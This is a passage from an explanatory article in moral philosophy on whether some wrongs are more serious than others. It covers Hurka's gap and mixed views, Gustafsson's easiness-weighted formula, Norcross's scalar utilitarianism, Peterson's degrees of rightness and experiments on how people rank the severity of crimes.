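Saunders considers several ways to avoid this problem. Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the standpoint of someone explaining behaviour from that of someone deciding what to do, and locates freedom in the second. Saunders replies that this doesn't tell us which beings to treat as free, for example that we should treat adults but not toddlers that way. Claudia Blöser treats freedom as a capacity that a person either has or lacks, though strong desires can make it harder to use. Saunders answers that, on Kant's definition, anyone who uses it is independent of all natural causes and so still fully free.

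In Frierson's defense of Kant, people are responsible for how they rank morality against self-interest and how firmly they keep to that ranking, not for every detail of what they do. He compares two chicken thieves. The depraved thief consistently puts herself first and steals when she thinks she can get away with it. The frail thief is committed to doing right but gives in when he is starving or when his friends pressure him. Both are responsible, but for different failings, so Frierson prefers to speak of kinds of responsibility.

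He thinks there is also room for degrees. Someone who gives in under torture is less frail than someone who gives in to a slight temptation. Someone who would neglect a duty in order to save his own life is less depraved than someone who would do so for an extra packet of sweetener in his tea. If the drugged thief could still deliberate at all, he is responsible at most for being frail in the face of a physical manipulation.

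This seems to answer the charge that Kant's theory rules out all such differences, since people who are fully free can still fail in better and worse ways. It doesn't give Saunders everything he asks for, because he also wants the theory to justify our judgments about particular people. Frierson thinks this is too much to ask, because Kant's metaphysics can show only that such judgments could be true, and evidence about anyone's will is always imperfect. He also doubts that we need very precise judgments, and would rather people judged each other less. He warns that someone who asks how responsible he will be for a theft he is about to commit is already making excuses.

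Even if Frierson is right, degrees of responsibility cannot replace degrees of wrongness. They can't explain why a calm killing seems much worse than an equally calm lying promise about lunch. Stranger still, if the two wrongs are equal and only responsibility varies, a calm liar deserves more blame than a killer in a rage he can barely control.

Frierson's examples don't avoid this problem, because they vary the temptation but keep the duty the same. If only the size of the temptation mattered, a man who lies about lunch to end a phone call two minutes sooner would be more depraved than a man who kills for a fortune.

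Kant's own account does better because it also includes how great an obstacle duty presents. If duty is a much greater obstacle to killing than to lying about lunch, the killer can be more culpable even though he was in a rage. Saunders leaves this factor out when he discusses Blöser, who concentrates on natural obstacles. But it is the factor that could distinguish the murder from the lie in seriousness, and it does so only if some duties are already stronger than others. A Kantian who relies on it still has to explain why they are stronger.

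### Duties with built-in exceptions

Other deontological theories face a similar problem even if they don't share Kant's view of freedom. Some judge an act by its type, such as theft or murder. They can treat murder as a worse type than theft, but Sinhababu objects that some thefts are worse than others. It is worse to steal a child's favourite stuffed animal than one she hardly cares about, and worse to steal food from the starving than from people with plenty. All of these acts are equally thefts, so being a theft cannot explain the differences. A theory could simply assign a level of wrongness to every possible act, but it would then be an endless list of unexplained facts.

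Hurka finds a less obvious gap in theories that write exceptions into each duty. He contrasts them with the theory of W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher who thought that duties can conflict. If a doctor could save several patients by killing one person for his organs, Ross would say that the duty to save lives counts in favour of the killing and the duty not to kill counts against it. The doctor should follow whichever duty is stronger in the circumstances.

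The alternative is to word the duties so that they never conflict. In Hurka's example, it is wrong to kill an innocent person unless doing so will save at least twenty lives, and it is wrong not to save up to nineteen lives unless saving them will involve killing. Hurka reports that the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought any coherent deontology must take this form, and that Alan Donagan later defended it against Ross.

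Such a theory can rank simple wrongs. The duty not to kill, with its exceptions included, can be stronger than the duty to keep promises, so murder can be worse than breaking a promise to meet for lunch. The theory therefore does not imply that all wrongs are equally serious, but it does imply that some are equally serious when they seem not to be.

Suppose a doctor has five patients who need transplants. He can kill one person and use the organs to save all five, or kill a different person, who has fewer healthy organs, and save only two. Both killings are wrong, because neither saves twenty lives. Hurka thinks that killing one to save two is the more serious wrong, and many people would agree. But both killings completely break the same duty. The duty to save lives doesn't make one worse than the other either, because it has an exception for cases where saving people would involve killing,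 so the three extra survivors make no difference to how wrong the killing is.

The same reasoning applies to any number of lives saved below the limit. A doctor who kills one person and saves nineteen does as serious a wrong as a doctor who kills one and saves nobody, while a doctor who kills one and saves twenty does nothing wrong. On this theory, if a doctor is determined to kill someone, choosing the victim whose organs will save the most people doesn't make the wrong any less serious unless he saves at least twenty.

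A defender might say that we are really judging motives, since a doctor who kills to save five people seems to have a better motive than one who kills to save two. Hurka answers by imagining doctors who kill only for pay. Killing still seems worse when fewer people are saved.

A more promising reply is that killing to save five comes closer to being permitted than killing to save two, because five is closer to twenty, and perhaps that makes it less serious. But this gives moral weight to saving five people by killing, and the theory holds that there is no duty to save them in that way. If those five lives can make the killing less wrong, they seem to be a reason for it, though one outweighed by the duty not to kill. That is Ross's view, which the built-in exceptions were supposed to replace.

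### "Forbidden" and "wronger"

Another argument that all wrongs are equally serious comes from grammar. Calling one act "more forbidden" than another sounds odd, and English has the words "crueller" and "worse" but not "wronger". Perhaps this is because wrongness has no degrees.

Sinhababu agrees that "righter" and "wronger" are not proper English, but he thinks we should add words to a language when it cannot express our thoughts, and he notes that "more wrong" is already grammatical. His Croatian friends tell him that their language has single words for "right", "righter" and "rightest" (*ispravno*, *ispravnije* and *najispravnije*). If grammar settled whether rightness comes in degrees, the answer would be different in Croatian and English.

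The philosopher Julia Driver proposed a different test, which Sinhababu discusses. People sometimes double a word to ask whether something has a property to a high degree, as in "Is it hot hot?" Driver thought that "right right" sounds odd, which suggests that rightness has no degrees. Sinhababu replies with a story in which two children fall from a boat into a stormy sea. Leif throws the only life preserver to one, and Inga jumps in to rescue the other. Leif might well say that what he did was right, but not "right right" like what Inga did. In any case, Driver allowed that "wrong wrong" might be acceptable, perhaps to distinguish murder from jaywalking, so her test does not support the view that all wrongs are equal.

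As the comparison with height showed, two acts can both be forbidden without being equally serious. Parking on a double yellow line and robbing a bank are both illegal, but the robbery is more serious. The lack of a common comparative form doesn't prove much by itself either. English speakers rarely say "iller", but they know that pneumonia is usually worse than a cold.

Grammar is equally weak evidence that wrongness does come in degrees. People say "very dead" and "deader than a doornail", but death does not come in degrees. Grammar can show whether speakers usually treat a property as graded, but not whether they are right to.

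Sinhababu's main argument for degrees of wrongness rests on comparing cases, not on grammar. He imagines that Betsy has promised to watch a documentary with her friend Daniel, but stays at home to play video games while he sits alone in the cinema. She could instead have burgled his house while he was out, or kept her promise and then blown up the cinema with everyone in it. It is very hard to believe that either would have been no worse than staying at home. A Stoic can still deny this, but the absence of the word "wronger" from the dictionary is not a good enough reason to do so.

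## How the seriousness of a wrong can be measured

We can see without a theory that blowing up a cinema is worse than breaking a promise to meet a friend there. Other comparisons are harder, because many wrong acts also do some good. A man may steal money to repay a debt, or a swimmer who could have saved ten people may choose to stop after six. To say how serious these wrongs are, we have to decide how much the repaid debt and the six lives count.

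In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Hurka discusses three answers. He works with Ross's theory, on which the stronger of two conflicting duties prevails. If an act breaks one duty and fulfils none, its seriousness is just the strength of the duty it breaks. The three answers differ when a wrong act also fulfils a weaker duty. Let *B* be the strength of the duty broken and *F* the strength of the duty fulfilled:

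- On the *absolute strength view*, seriousness = *B*.
- On the *gap view*, seriousness = *B* − *F*.
- On the *mixed view*, seriousness = *w* × *B* + (1 − *w*) × (*B* − *F*), where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much absolute strength counts.

The last formula simplifies to *B* − (1 − *w*) × *F*, so the mixed view subtracts only part of the value for the fulfilled duty.

Hurka imagines one act that breaks a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, and another that breaks a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1. On the absolute strength view, which counts only the strength of the duty broken, the first act is worse, by 10 to 6. On the gap view, which counts the difference between the two duties, the second is worse, by 5 to 4. On a mixed view that weights both measures equally, the first is worse, by 7 to 5.5, and the second becomes worse only if the gap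 gets more than four fifths of the weight.

If each act breaks only one duty, the absolute strength view can rank wrongs using only a ranking of duties by strength. The gap and mixed views also require a measure of how far apart duties are in strength, and a true zero, since some acts fulfil no duty.

Hurka thinks Ross's theory requires such numbers anyway. When several duties favour an act, we have to add their strengths, and when an act has only some chance of fulfilling a duty, we multiply the duty's strength by that chance. But numbers accurate enough for most decisions may still be too rough for the gap view, because an error that is small relative to a duty's strength can be large relative to the gap. If the duty of strength 10 in Hurka's example really had a strength of 11.5, the first act's gap would be 5.5 and the order would reverse.

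### Saving six people instead of ten

Hurka tests the measures on a man who ought to save ten people from drowning but saves only six, because he doesn't want to miss the start of a television programme. If each life counts as one unit, his wrong scores 10 on the absolute strength view. It would score the same if he had saved nobody, which is hard to believe. On the gap view it scores 4, because the six people he saved count in his favour.

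Someone who prefers absolute strength could reply that the man had ten duties, one to each person, and broke only four. That gives the right answer if the six people he saved were among the ten. But Hurka also considers a version with two lakes, in which the man should save ten people in one lake but instead saves six in the other because it takes less time. He then breaks all ten duties and fulfils six different ones, so the absolute strength view again gives 10, while the gap view still gives 4.

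The gap between what someone did and what they should have done has to be measured as an amount, not a proportion. Someone who gives a child one sweet instead of two leaves half of the duty undone, while someone who saves six people instead of ten leaves only two fifths undone. If seriousness depended on the proportion, withholding the sweet would be the more serious wrong.

### Stealing to pay a debt

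The gap view does less well with a case that Hurka takes from Brad Cokelet. A man steals money to pay a debt to someone else, though all things considered he ought not to steal it. Suppose the duty not to steal has a strength of 10 and the duty to pay the debt a strength of 9. The theft then scores 10 on the absolute strength view but only 1 on the gap view, a tenth of what a theft that served no duty would score. Hurka doesn't think that paying the debt makes the theft so much less serious, and the victim, who has lost just as much money, would probably agree.

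He has the same reaction to a doctor who kills one person for organs that save five and to someone who pushes a man in front of a runaway trolley to stop it from hitting five people. He doubts that either killer should feel much less guilt because five people lived. A court would probably impose the usual punishment for murder, reduced only slightly.

A defender of the gap view might say that the theft only supplies the money and does not itself fulfil the duty to pay the debt. *F* would then be zero, and the two views would agree. Hurka answers that pushing the man does itself save the five, yet people who condemn the transplant do not usually think the push is less serious. The defender can also accept the low scores. Legal punishment is an imperfect guide to seriousness, since courts have good reasons to deter doctors from killing people for their organs, however serious each killing really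 is. Hurka admits that he has no decisive argument against using the gap view for every wrong. But the view has a strange result in tragic conflicts such as Agamemnon's choice between killing his daughter and failing his army, where the duties are about equally strong and the gap is close to zero.

Permissions raise the same question as duties. Suppose morality lets people prefer one unit of their own happiness to as many as five units for others, and someone takes one unit for himself when he could have given others ten. Hurka thinks we should subtract from the ten the five units the person was free to withhold, which leaves a shortfall of five.

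Self-defence seems different. Suppose a man is attacked and deliberately does his attacker twice the harm he is allowed to do. If he is terrified, he deserves less blame. But if he is calm and acts from malice, Hurka doubts that we should subtract the permitted harm when measuring how serious the wrong is.

### Counting both strength and gap

Hurka concludes that the gap view is right for duties to do good and suggests the mixed view for deontological duties. A pure absolute strength view of killing would have the same fault as the theories with built-in exceptions, because it would make killing one person to save nineteen as serious as killing one person to save nobody.

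He illustrates the mixed view with the same limit of twenty lives, below which killing an innocent person is wrong. The duty not to kill exactly balances the duty to save twenty people, so the two are equally strong. A killing that saves nobody is therefore as serious as letting twenty people die when one ought to save them. The scores below are in lives, and the mixed view weights strength and gap equally.

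| Lives saved by killing one person | Absolute strength | Gap | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |

The choice of measure affects how we judge people who choose the lesser of two harms. The doctor discussed earlier is determined to kill, and chooses a victim whose organs will save five people over one whose organs would save two. On the absolute strength view, his choice makes the wrong no less serious. On the gap view, it makes the wrong less serious by three lives, and on the mixed view by one and a half.

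The bottom row shows the mixed view's main attraction and its main difficulty. The gap view makes killing one person to save nineteen no more serious than failing to save one person, and Hurka reports that the philosopher Derek Parfit called such a killing only "slightly wrong". Most people would expect the killer to feel more than slight guilt, so the mixed view's score of 10.5 is more believable. But if the killing saves one more life, it is permissible and its score falls to 0. It is odd that saving the twentieth life lowers the score by 10.5 points when saving each of the other nineteen lowers it by only half a point.

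Hurka accepts this result. He thinks that when someone breaks a deontological duty, it matters in itself that the act is wrong, because the full strength of the duty then begins to count. The size of the drop depends on how strong the duty is. If someone breaks a promise for the sake of slightly less good than would justify breaking it, the drop is small, because the duty to keep promises is much weaker than the duty not to kill.

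The defender of a mixed view also has to find weights that suit every case, which is hard. With equal weights, the theft that pays a debt scores 5.5, little more than half the score of an ordinary theft, although Hurka thought the payment made no large difference. If absolute strength gets four fifths of the weight, the same theft scores 8.2, which seems closer to what he had in mind. But then killing one to save nineteen scores 16.2, and the drop at the twentieth life is even larger than with equal weights.

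Using different measures for different duties affects people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose someone can kill one person to save five, and thinks consequentialism and deontology equally likely. If he refuses and consequentialism is true, the survival of the one person counts fully in his favour, so the seriousness of the wrong is 5 − 1 = 4. If he kills and deontology is true, the five lives count only partly in his favour. Hurka thinks this gives him some reason not to kill. The argument assumes that we can compare seriousness across the two theories, which Hurka acknowledges is difficult. He also grants that his combination of measures is untidy, and that people who value simplicity may prefer to measure every wrong by the gap.

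### How hard it was to do better

None of Hurka's measures takes into account how hard it would have been to do the right thing. Gustafsson, who is extending consequentialism, thinks this difficulty affects how wrong an act is. He begins with the shortfall from the best available outcome, which is the gap view applied to consequences. He then gives each option a degree of easiness from 0 (impossible) to 1 (no difficulty).

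Easiness here means how easily the person could bring himself to choose the act. A soldier who decides to throw himself on a landmine to save his comrades will probably succeed, but making that decision is extremely hard. Suppose someone does an act worth 10 when he could have done one worth 100. The shortfall is 90 however easy the better act was, but Gustafsson thinks the act he did is more wrong if the better one had an easiness of 0.9 rather than 0.1.

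The philosopher Björn Eriksson had already proposed a formula for this. It multiplies the shortfall by the easiness of the better act and divides the result by the easiness of the act the person did, using whichever better act gives the highest score. Folke Tersman found a counterexample with three options:

| Option | Value | Easiness |
|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 0.1 |
| Second | 100 | 0.001 |
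| Third | 0 | 0.899 |

Eriksson's formula gives the second option a score of 100 and the third about 11.2. By this measure, an act that is almost the best possible is nearly nine times as wrong as one that does no good, simply because the almost-best act is so hard to do.

Gustafsson proposes three conditions that rule out such results:

- *Dominance*: if one available act has better consequences than another, it is not more wrong.
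- *Supervenience*: if two available acts have equally good consequences, they are equally wrong, or both right.
- *Continuity*: it is always possible to improve an act's consequences by so little that the wrongness of every available act changes by as little as we like.

Dominance and continuity together imply supervenience. Suppose two acts had equally good consequences but one was more wrong. If we slightly improved the consequences of the more wrong act, dominance would imply that it was no longer more wrong than the other. A tiny improvement would then cause a sudden change in wrongness, which continuity rules out.

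Gustafsson's own formula meets all three conditions. It starts from the value of what the person did and goes up to the value of the best option. Each unit of value on the way counts in proportion to how easy it would have been to achieve at least that much. In symbols, if *V*(*x*) is the value of the act *x*, *V*\* is the value of the best option, and *E*(*z*) is the easiness of the easiest option worth at least *z*, then:

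*W*(*x*) = ∫ *E*(*z*) d*z*, from *z* = *V*(*x*) to *z* = *V*\*

In one of Gustafsson's examples, with some details added, a man stays at home all weekend and does no good. He could have organized a charity concert worth 1,000 units, with an easiness of 0.5, so his wrong scores 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. Now suppose he could also have made a donation worth 500 units, with an easiness of 0.99. The first 500 units now count at 0.99 and the other 500 at 0.5, so his wrong scores 495 + 250 = 745. The higher score seems right, because in the second case he could so easily have done something useful.

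This feature makes the formula useful for judging the lesser evil. In the earlier example of the two bank clerks, suppose refusing the gang's demands is worth 100 with an easiness of 0.2, handing over the savings is worth 90 with an easiness of 0.9, and handing over the customer's address is worth 0. The clerk who gives up the savings falls short by 10 units that were very hard to achieve, so his wrong scores 10 × 0.2 = 2. The clerk who gives up the address scores 90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2 = 83. He can say that refusing was almost too much to ask of him, but that doesn't excuse his failure to hand over the savings instead, which would have been much easier.

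Applying the formula requires knowing the differences in value between outcomes and having a scale on which an easiness of 0.8 is twice an easiness of 0.4. It is hard to see how anyone would measure easiness so precisely. Gustafsson stays neutral between rival accounts of difficulty.

Eriksson objects to supervenience because he thinks it is more wrong to go to extra trouble to do wrong than to do an equally harmful wrong because it is easy. Suppose the best act is worth 100 and has an easiness of 0.5, and two other acts are each worth 10, one with an easiness of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Eriksson's formula gives the easy wrong a seriousness of 50 and the hard one 450, while Gustafsson's gives both 45. Gustafsson replies that it may be evil to go to extra trouble to do wrong, but that nothing in consequentialism makes the act itself worse.

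A similar reply creates a problem for Gustafsson's own view. A miser may find it very hard to give £100 to someone in desperate need, while a generous person would find it easy. If the easiness is 0.1 for the miser and 0.9 for the generous person, the miser's refusal counts as only a ninth as serious as the generous person's, even though his selfishness makes it hard for him to give. Gustafsson could count only difficulties that come from the sacrifice, which might be the same for both. But it may be simpler to say that the two refusals are equally serious and that difficulty affects how much blame each person deserves.

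Gustafsson's best argument for considering difficulty when measuring how wrong an act is is that every plausible theory already does so to some extent. Nobody acts wrongly by failing to do the impossible, so it is natural to think that failing to do something almost impossible is less wrong than failing to do something easy.

### Better and worse without a line

All these measures rate an act by how far it falls below a line between right and wrong. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, Norcross argues that consequentialists should give up that line. In his example, people ought to give 10 percent of their income to charity. Smith is deciding between giving 9 and 10 percent, and Jones, who earns the same, between 11 and 12. Only Smith risks acting wrongly, but an extra 1 percent from either man would help the poor equally, so a utilitarian with time to persuade only one of them has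 no reason to choose Smith over Jones.

Norcross then makes the amounts at stake slightly unequal. Smith and Jones are now each required to donate $10,000. Smith is wavering between $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. If the line between right and wrong mattered in itself, persuading Smith should be more important, but Norcross says no utilitarian would think so. He also thinks any line would be arbitrary, even one that counts only the best act as right. Similarly, we give medals to the first three runners in a race, but we could have honoured only the winner, or the first four.

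He concludes that the basic moral facts about an act are how much better or worse it is than the alternatives, and that there is no further fact that it is right or that morality demands it. On this view, a doctor who could risk his life to fight an epidemic in a remote village would do best to go, but he has no duty to. Howard-Snyder and Norcross (1993), in *A consequentialist case for rejecting the right*, had already argued that consequentialists cannot make sense of the concept of wrongness.

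The charity example shows that a utilitarian should not give the line any extra weight, but as the comparison with height makes clear, it doesn't show that there is no line. On the gap view, giving 9 percent when one ought to give 10 is a wrong of size 1, and giving 8 percent is a wrong of size 2, so dropping from 10 percent to 9 matters no more than dropping from 9 to 8. Norcross's argument is stronger against the mixed view, which does give crossing the line extra weight, but Hurka does not apply that view to duties to do good.

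Many people struggle most with Norcross's claim that murder is not fundamentally wrong, only much worse than the alternatives. Critics also object that a theory without demands cannot guide action. Norcross answers that reasons can guide us without being commands. If I think cauliflower is better for me than pizza, I have a reason to choose it, and the bigger the difference, the stronger the reason. He adds that it may be useful for a society to keep talking about right and wrong, just as it may be useful to follow simple rules.

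His theory requires us to know how good the outcomes of the available acts are and by how much they differ. Once we know this, then on his theory we can fully assess the clerk who gave up the savings by saying that he did something much better than giving up the address and somewhat worse than refusing.

Sinhababu accepts most of this but thinks it would be extreme to stop calling acts right and wrong. He thinks "right" depends on context, as "tall" does. A seven-storey building is tall in a small town but not in midtown Manhattan. In his example, Toby gives 40 percent of his income to charity. Compared with what most people give, this is clearly right. But if Toby is choosing between giving 40 percent and giving 50, and the extra money would only buy him comforts, it is tempting to say the right thing is to give 50. Sinhababu thinks the consequences of giving 40 percent are equally good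 in either context, but the context changes how good they must be for the act to count as right. He leaves open exactly how the context does this.

In the case of the two clerks, this implies that handing over the savings is right compared with handing over the address, and wrong compared with refusing. Both descriptions sound natural. But the customer who has lost his savings may want to know whether the clerk wronged him, and "it depends on the comparison" barely answers that question. Sinhababu can reply that the amount of good the clerk failed to do determines how serious the act was, and that this amount doesn't depend on the comparison.

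Hurka thinks that some right acts are more *importantly* right than others. Jean Chrétien, a former prime minister of Canada, has often said that he is proud of keeping his country out of the Iraq War. If the decision was right, Hurka thinks Chrétien is entitled to more pride in it than in a good minor appointment. The difference in value between a right act and its alternative is the wrong measure of this importance, because someone who rightly saves ten people in one lake when he could have saved six in another deserves credit for ten lives, not four.

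### Acts that are partly right and partly wrong

Peterson places some acts in a grey area between right and wrong because he believes that several separate considerations, such as total well-being and equality, help to make acts right. When no act is best in every respect, he thinks, each available act is right only to some degree. In one of his examples, someone chooses between three ways of distributing well-being:

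| Act | Alice's well-being | Bob's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 49 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Act A produces the most well-being, act C produces perfect equality, and act B does well in both respects but is best in neither. Peterson suggests that B might be right to degree 0.99, where 1 is entirely right, and A and C to about degree 0.5.

The suggestion about B seems reasonable. But Alice and Bob are both better off under A than under C, so it is hard to accept that A and C are equally right just because C leaves Alice and Bob equally badly off. Peterson offers the numbers only as an illustration, and he could give equality less weight. But he would then need to say how much less, so his theory needs weights as much as Hurka's mixed view does. It also needs a measure of how well each act does in each respect.

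One argument for such in-between verdicts is that without them a slight change in circumstances can make an entirely right act entirely wrong. Roger Crisp (2016), in *Rightness, Parsimony, and Consequentialism*, defends the traditional view against this charge of "deontic leaps". One possible defence, suggested by the gap view, is that an act just short of right is only a slightly serious wrong, so nothing important has changed suddenly.

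Howard-Snyder (2015), in *Degrees and Dimensions of Rightness*, makes two criticisms of an earlier version of Peterson's theory. The first concerns his claim that rightness has degrees only because there are several moral considerations. On that version, if well-being were all that mattered, the act that produced the most of it would be entirely right and every other act entirely wrong. Howard-Snyder thinks there would still be degrees, because we would still need them for giving advice, assigning blame and feeling guilt.

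She gives the example of her two teenage sons, who will one day go to parties where there is alcohol. She might tell them not to drink, to call her for a ride at any hour if they do, and never to drive home drunk. The advice ranks three options, and she thinks the ranking reflects how right or wrong they are. A son who drinks and then calls her has not done what she most wanted, but he has done much better than one who drives home drunk.

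One could object that this shows only degrees of wrongness. A surface can be completely flat in just one way, but it can be bumpy to many degrees. Perhaps, similarly, only not drinking is right, and the other two options are wrong to different degrees. Howard-Snyder thinks the comparison with flatness is weaker when the best option is heroic and many others are only slightly less good. If giving 10 percent of one's income is enough to act rightly, giving 20 percent seems even more right. In such cases rightness seems more like height, since one man can be barely tall and another very tall.

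Howard-Snyder also discusses a case that is harder for her view to handle. Someone can press any one of ten buttons at no cost to herself. The first saves one person, the second saves two, and so on up to ten. Pressing the ninth button would be perverse, and it sounds wrong to call it almost completely right. If each life saved cost her $1,000, we might judge her more kindly for pressing it, which seems to support Peterson's idea that acts are right or wrong by degrees only when different considerations conflict. Howard-Snyder answers that the cost is an excuse, not a moral reason against saving the tenth person. If it were a moral reason, Peterson's theory would imply that someone who paid to save all ten was acting partly wrongly.

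The gap view explains the second case better than the first. It can explain why pressing the ninth button for no reason is so disturbing. The wrong scores 1, a tenth of the score for letting everyone die, but it is still as serious as letting one person die when saving him would require no sacrifice. Calling the act "almost completely right" is misleading because it compares the act with the nine lives she saved and makes the tenth life sound unimportant.

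Her second criticism is that someone who does the best she can has acted entirely rightly, even if she had to leave some duty unfulfilled. In a case she adapts from Ross, Joe is driving to meet a friend for lunch when a child runs into the road and he hits her. The accident is not his fault, but the child will die unless he stays to help, and he has no working phone. On Howard-Snyder's reading of Peterson, helping the child is much more right than going to lunch, but not entirely right, because Joe breaks his promise. She adds that Peterson would have Joe choose at random, with the odds heavily in favour of helping, which she thinks is crazy advice. In her view, Joe should simply help the child. He may regret missing lunch, but he has nothing to feel guilty about, and his friend should no longer be annoyed after hearing what happened.

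She makes the point more forcefully with a rescuer who sees three people on one rock and one on another. The rescuer saves the three first, and the fourth drowns before she can reach him. If her act was partly wrong, there should be something else she ought to have done. But she could not have saved all four, and saving only the one would have been worse. Peterson might say she should have tossed a weighted coin. But if she tosses it and then saves the three, the fourth person still drowns, so by his standard her act is still partly wrong.

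Peterson could reply that calling the rescuer's act "partly wrong" means only that there was a strong reason to save the man who drowned, and does not criticize the rescuer. Howard-Snyder can accept that there was such a reason, since she thinks it explains why regret is appropriate. But she would deny that the act was even slightly wrong, because the rescuer had no better option.

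## How people judge the severity of transgressions

Hurka and Gustafsson test their measures of seriousness against intuitions about particular cases. Hurka, for example, relies on the intuition that killing one person to save two is worse than killing one to save five. So it matters whether people share such intuitions and how stable they are. In experiments, people readily rank wrongs that differ greatly in seriousness. But they often treat two wrongs as equal when one plainly does more harm, and the wording of the question affects how often they do this.

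### Agreement about which crimes are worse

Legal scholars have often doubted that people agree about how serious crimes are. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) quotes one sceptic, David Dolinko, who challenges readers to rank a list of crimes. The list includes attempted burglary, insider trading, negligent killing with a car, and bribing a mine-safety inspector, and most people would hesitate to rank them.

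In *Concordance & Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, Robinson and Kurzban (2007) found much more agreement about familiar crimes. They asked people to rank the offenders in 24 short scenarios by how much punishment each deserved. In one scenario, a customer at an all-you-can-eat buffet breaks the rules by taking two whole pies home for a friend. In another, a man kidnaps, rapes and tortures a young girl, and strangles her after her parents pay the ransom. The rest included thefts, assaults, robberies and killings, some in self-defence or under duress.

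Jones and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when there is no agreement between rankings and 1 when they are identical. For the 24 crimes it was 0.95, about the same as when people compare the brightness of groups of spots. Readers of travel magazines who rank eight destinations typically reach about 0.52, and economists who ranked the top 20 journals in their field reached only 0.095.

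The comparison with brightness somewhat overstates how much people agree, because it is easy to agree that murdering a child is worse than taking two pies. Robinson and his co-authors later explained that they had built the 24 scenarios only from principles they knew nearly everyone accepted (quoted in Braman, Kahan and Hoffman's 2010 reply, *A Core of Agreement*). Orin Kerr notes in a review for Jotwell that rankings varied widely when Robinson and Kurzban asked people to rank 12 more controversial cases, involving, for example, drugs, prostitution and late-term abortion. Braman and colleagues also argue that judgments of criminal wrongdoing differ significantly between cultural groups.

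This disagreement does not undermine the graded view. Its defenders can say that the crimes Dolinko discusses are incomparable, or that people are unsure how to rank them.

Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013), in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, tested the agreement again, using 12 of the original scenarios and 530 people recruited online. About half read the scenarios unchanged. The rest read versions that added details about six of the offenders. For example, a man who stole a T-shirt later apologized and paid for it, and a man who stole a drill had already served time for a similar theft. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein conclude that agreement about how to rank traditional crimes is relatively strong, but that it rests as much on practical concerns, such as whether the offender is dangerous or treatable, as on what he deserves. They found only weak agreement about the actual punishments.

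Jones and colleagues attribute disagreement about punishments to disagreement about the harshest one. A society must choose its harshest punishment, which might be death, life in prison or fifteen years in prison, before it can arrange the others below it. Two people who disagree about this maximum will disagree about almost every sentence, even if they rank the crimes in the same order.

The rankings are therefore only ordinal, so they don't give the distances between wrongs that Hurka's gap view and Gustafsson's formula require. They also concern deserved punishment, so someone who holds the flat view could say that the kidnapper is crueller than the man with the pies, and so more to blame, but that his act is no more wrong.

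### Scaling up and scaling down

*Reluctance to Downplay* (Geiser, Silver and Small, 2025) reports seven experiments in which 6,075 American adults compared crimes two at a time. They distinguished more sharply between two crimes when moving from the less serious to the more serious than when moving in the other direction.

In the first experiment, 1,168 people read about the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whom more than 80 women had accused of violent sexual assault, and the comedian Louis CK, whom five women had accused of milder sexual misconduct. They rated how much punishment each man should receive, from 0 for none to 10 for the death penalty. People who read about Louis CK first gave him 4.92 on average and then gave Weinstein 7.85, a rise of 2.93. People who read about Weinstein first gave him 7.57 and then gave Louis CK 5.49, a fall of only about 2.1. Only 5.8 percent of those who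 read about Louis CK first gave both men the same punishment, compared with 16.8 percent of those who read about Weinstein first.

Geiser and colleagues then asked people to choose prison sentences for pairs of convicted offenders. In an experiment with 585 people, the crimes in each pair differed in scale, such as attacking one person with a knife or attacking two. People who began with the lesser crime added an average of 6.5 years for the worse one, while people who began with the worse crime took off 2.3 years for the lesser one. They gave both offenders the same sentence 23 percent of the time when the lesser crime came first and 63 percent of the time when the worse crime came first. In a similar experiment with 584 people, the crimes differed in kind, such as threatening a cashier with a fist or with a gun. People added an average of 7.5 years when the worse crime came second and took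 off 4.1 years when the lesser crime did, though order had no clear effect on the sentences for the two robberies.

On a scale from 1 to 11, people also raised their ratings by more than they lowered them, even though most started above the middle and so had more room to go down. This suggests that the result isn't just due to prison sentences having more room to go up than down.

### "Equally wrong"

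To rule out the possibility that anger at the worse crime carries over to the next one, Geiser and colleagues showed 593 people both crimes side by side. Some people were asked which crime was more morally wrong and which offender should get more punishment, while the others were asked which was less wrong and which should get less punishment. Everyone could also answer that the two were equal. The five pairs included killing one person or three, kidnapping two children or four, and sexually assaulting an adult or a child. The table gives the percentage of "equal" answers.

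| Judgment | Asked which was more | Asked which was less |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved punishment | 34.8 | 59.9 |
| Moral wrongness | 77.1 | 85.3 |

The bottom row seems to support the Stoics. Whichever question they were asked, people usually said the two crimes were equally wrong, even though one did more harm.

However, many of these people also thought the worse crime deserved more punishment. People whose questions used the word "more" called the crimes equally wrong 77.1 percent of the time and chose a heavier punishment for the worse crime 63.8 percent of the time. These figures add up to 140.9 percent, so people must have given both answers at least 40.9 percent of the time.

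This combination has several possible explanations. Some people may have used "wrong" as a yes-or-no word, as Hurka does, and meant only that neither crime was permissible. Others may have counted wrongs, as Cicero did when he compared killing a slave with killing a father, and thought that someone who kills three people does three wrongs, each as bad as any other killing. And some may have been thinking about the offender's state of mind, since a man who carelessly kills three people may have been no more careless than a man who kills one.

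None of these thoughts implies that all wrongs are equally serious. The crimes in each pair were also of the same general type, so the experiment did not test whether people would call robbing a shop as wrong as killing three people.

### Why people avoid saying "less bad"

Geiser and colleagues think that people are afraid of seeming to play down a crime. Saying that Weinstein's conduct was worse than Louis CK's doesn't suggest that either man's conduct was acceptable, but saying that Louis CK's was less bad may sound like excusing him.

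Geiser and colleagues tested this explanation by asking 1,573 people about two drunk drivers, one who had killed one pedestrian and one who had killed three. Some people judged how much punishment the drivers *should* receive according to their own feelings. They answered "equal" 27.2 percent of the time when asked who should get more, and 45.8 percent of the time when asked who should get less. Others predicted what punishment the drivers *would* receive in court. They answered "equal" 12.5 and 16.6 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. If people simply failed to notice differences when comparing downwards, they should have failed to notice them when making predictions too. Predictions, however, reveal less about the moral character of the person who makes them. The researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of question may also differ in other ways, because what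 someone should get seems more subjective than what he would get.

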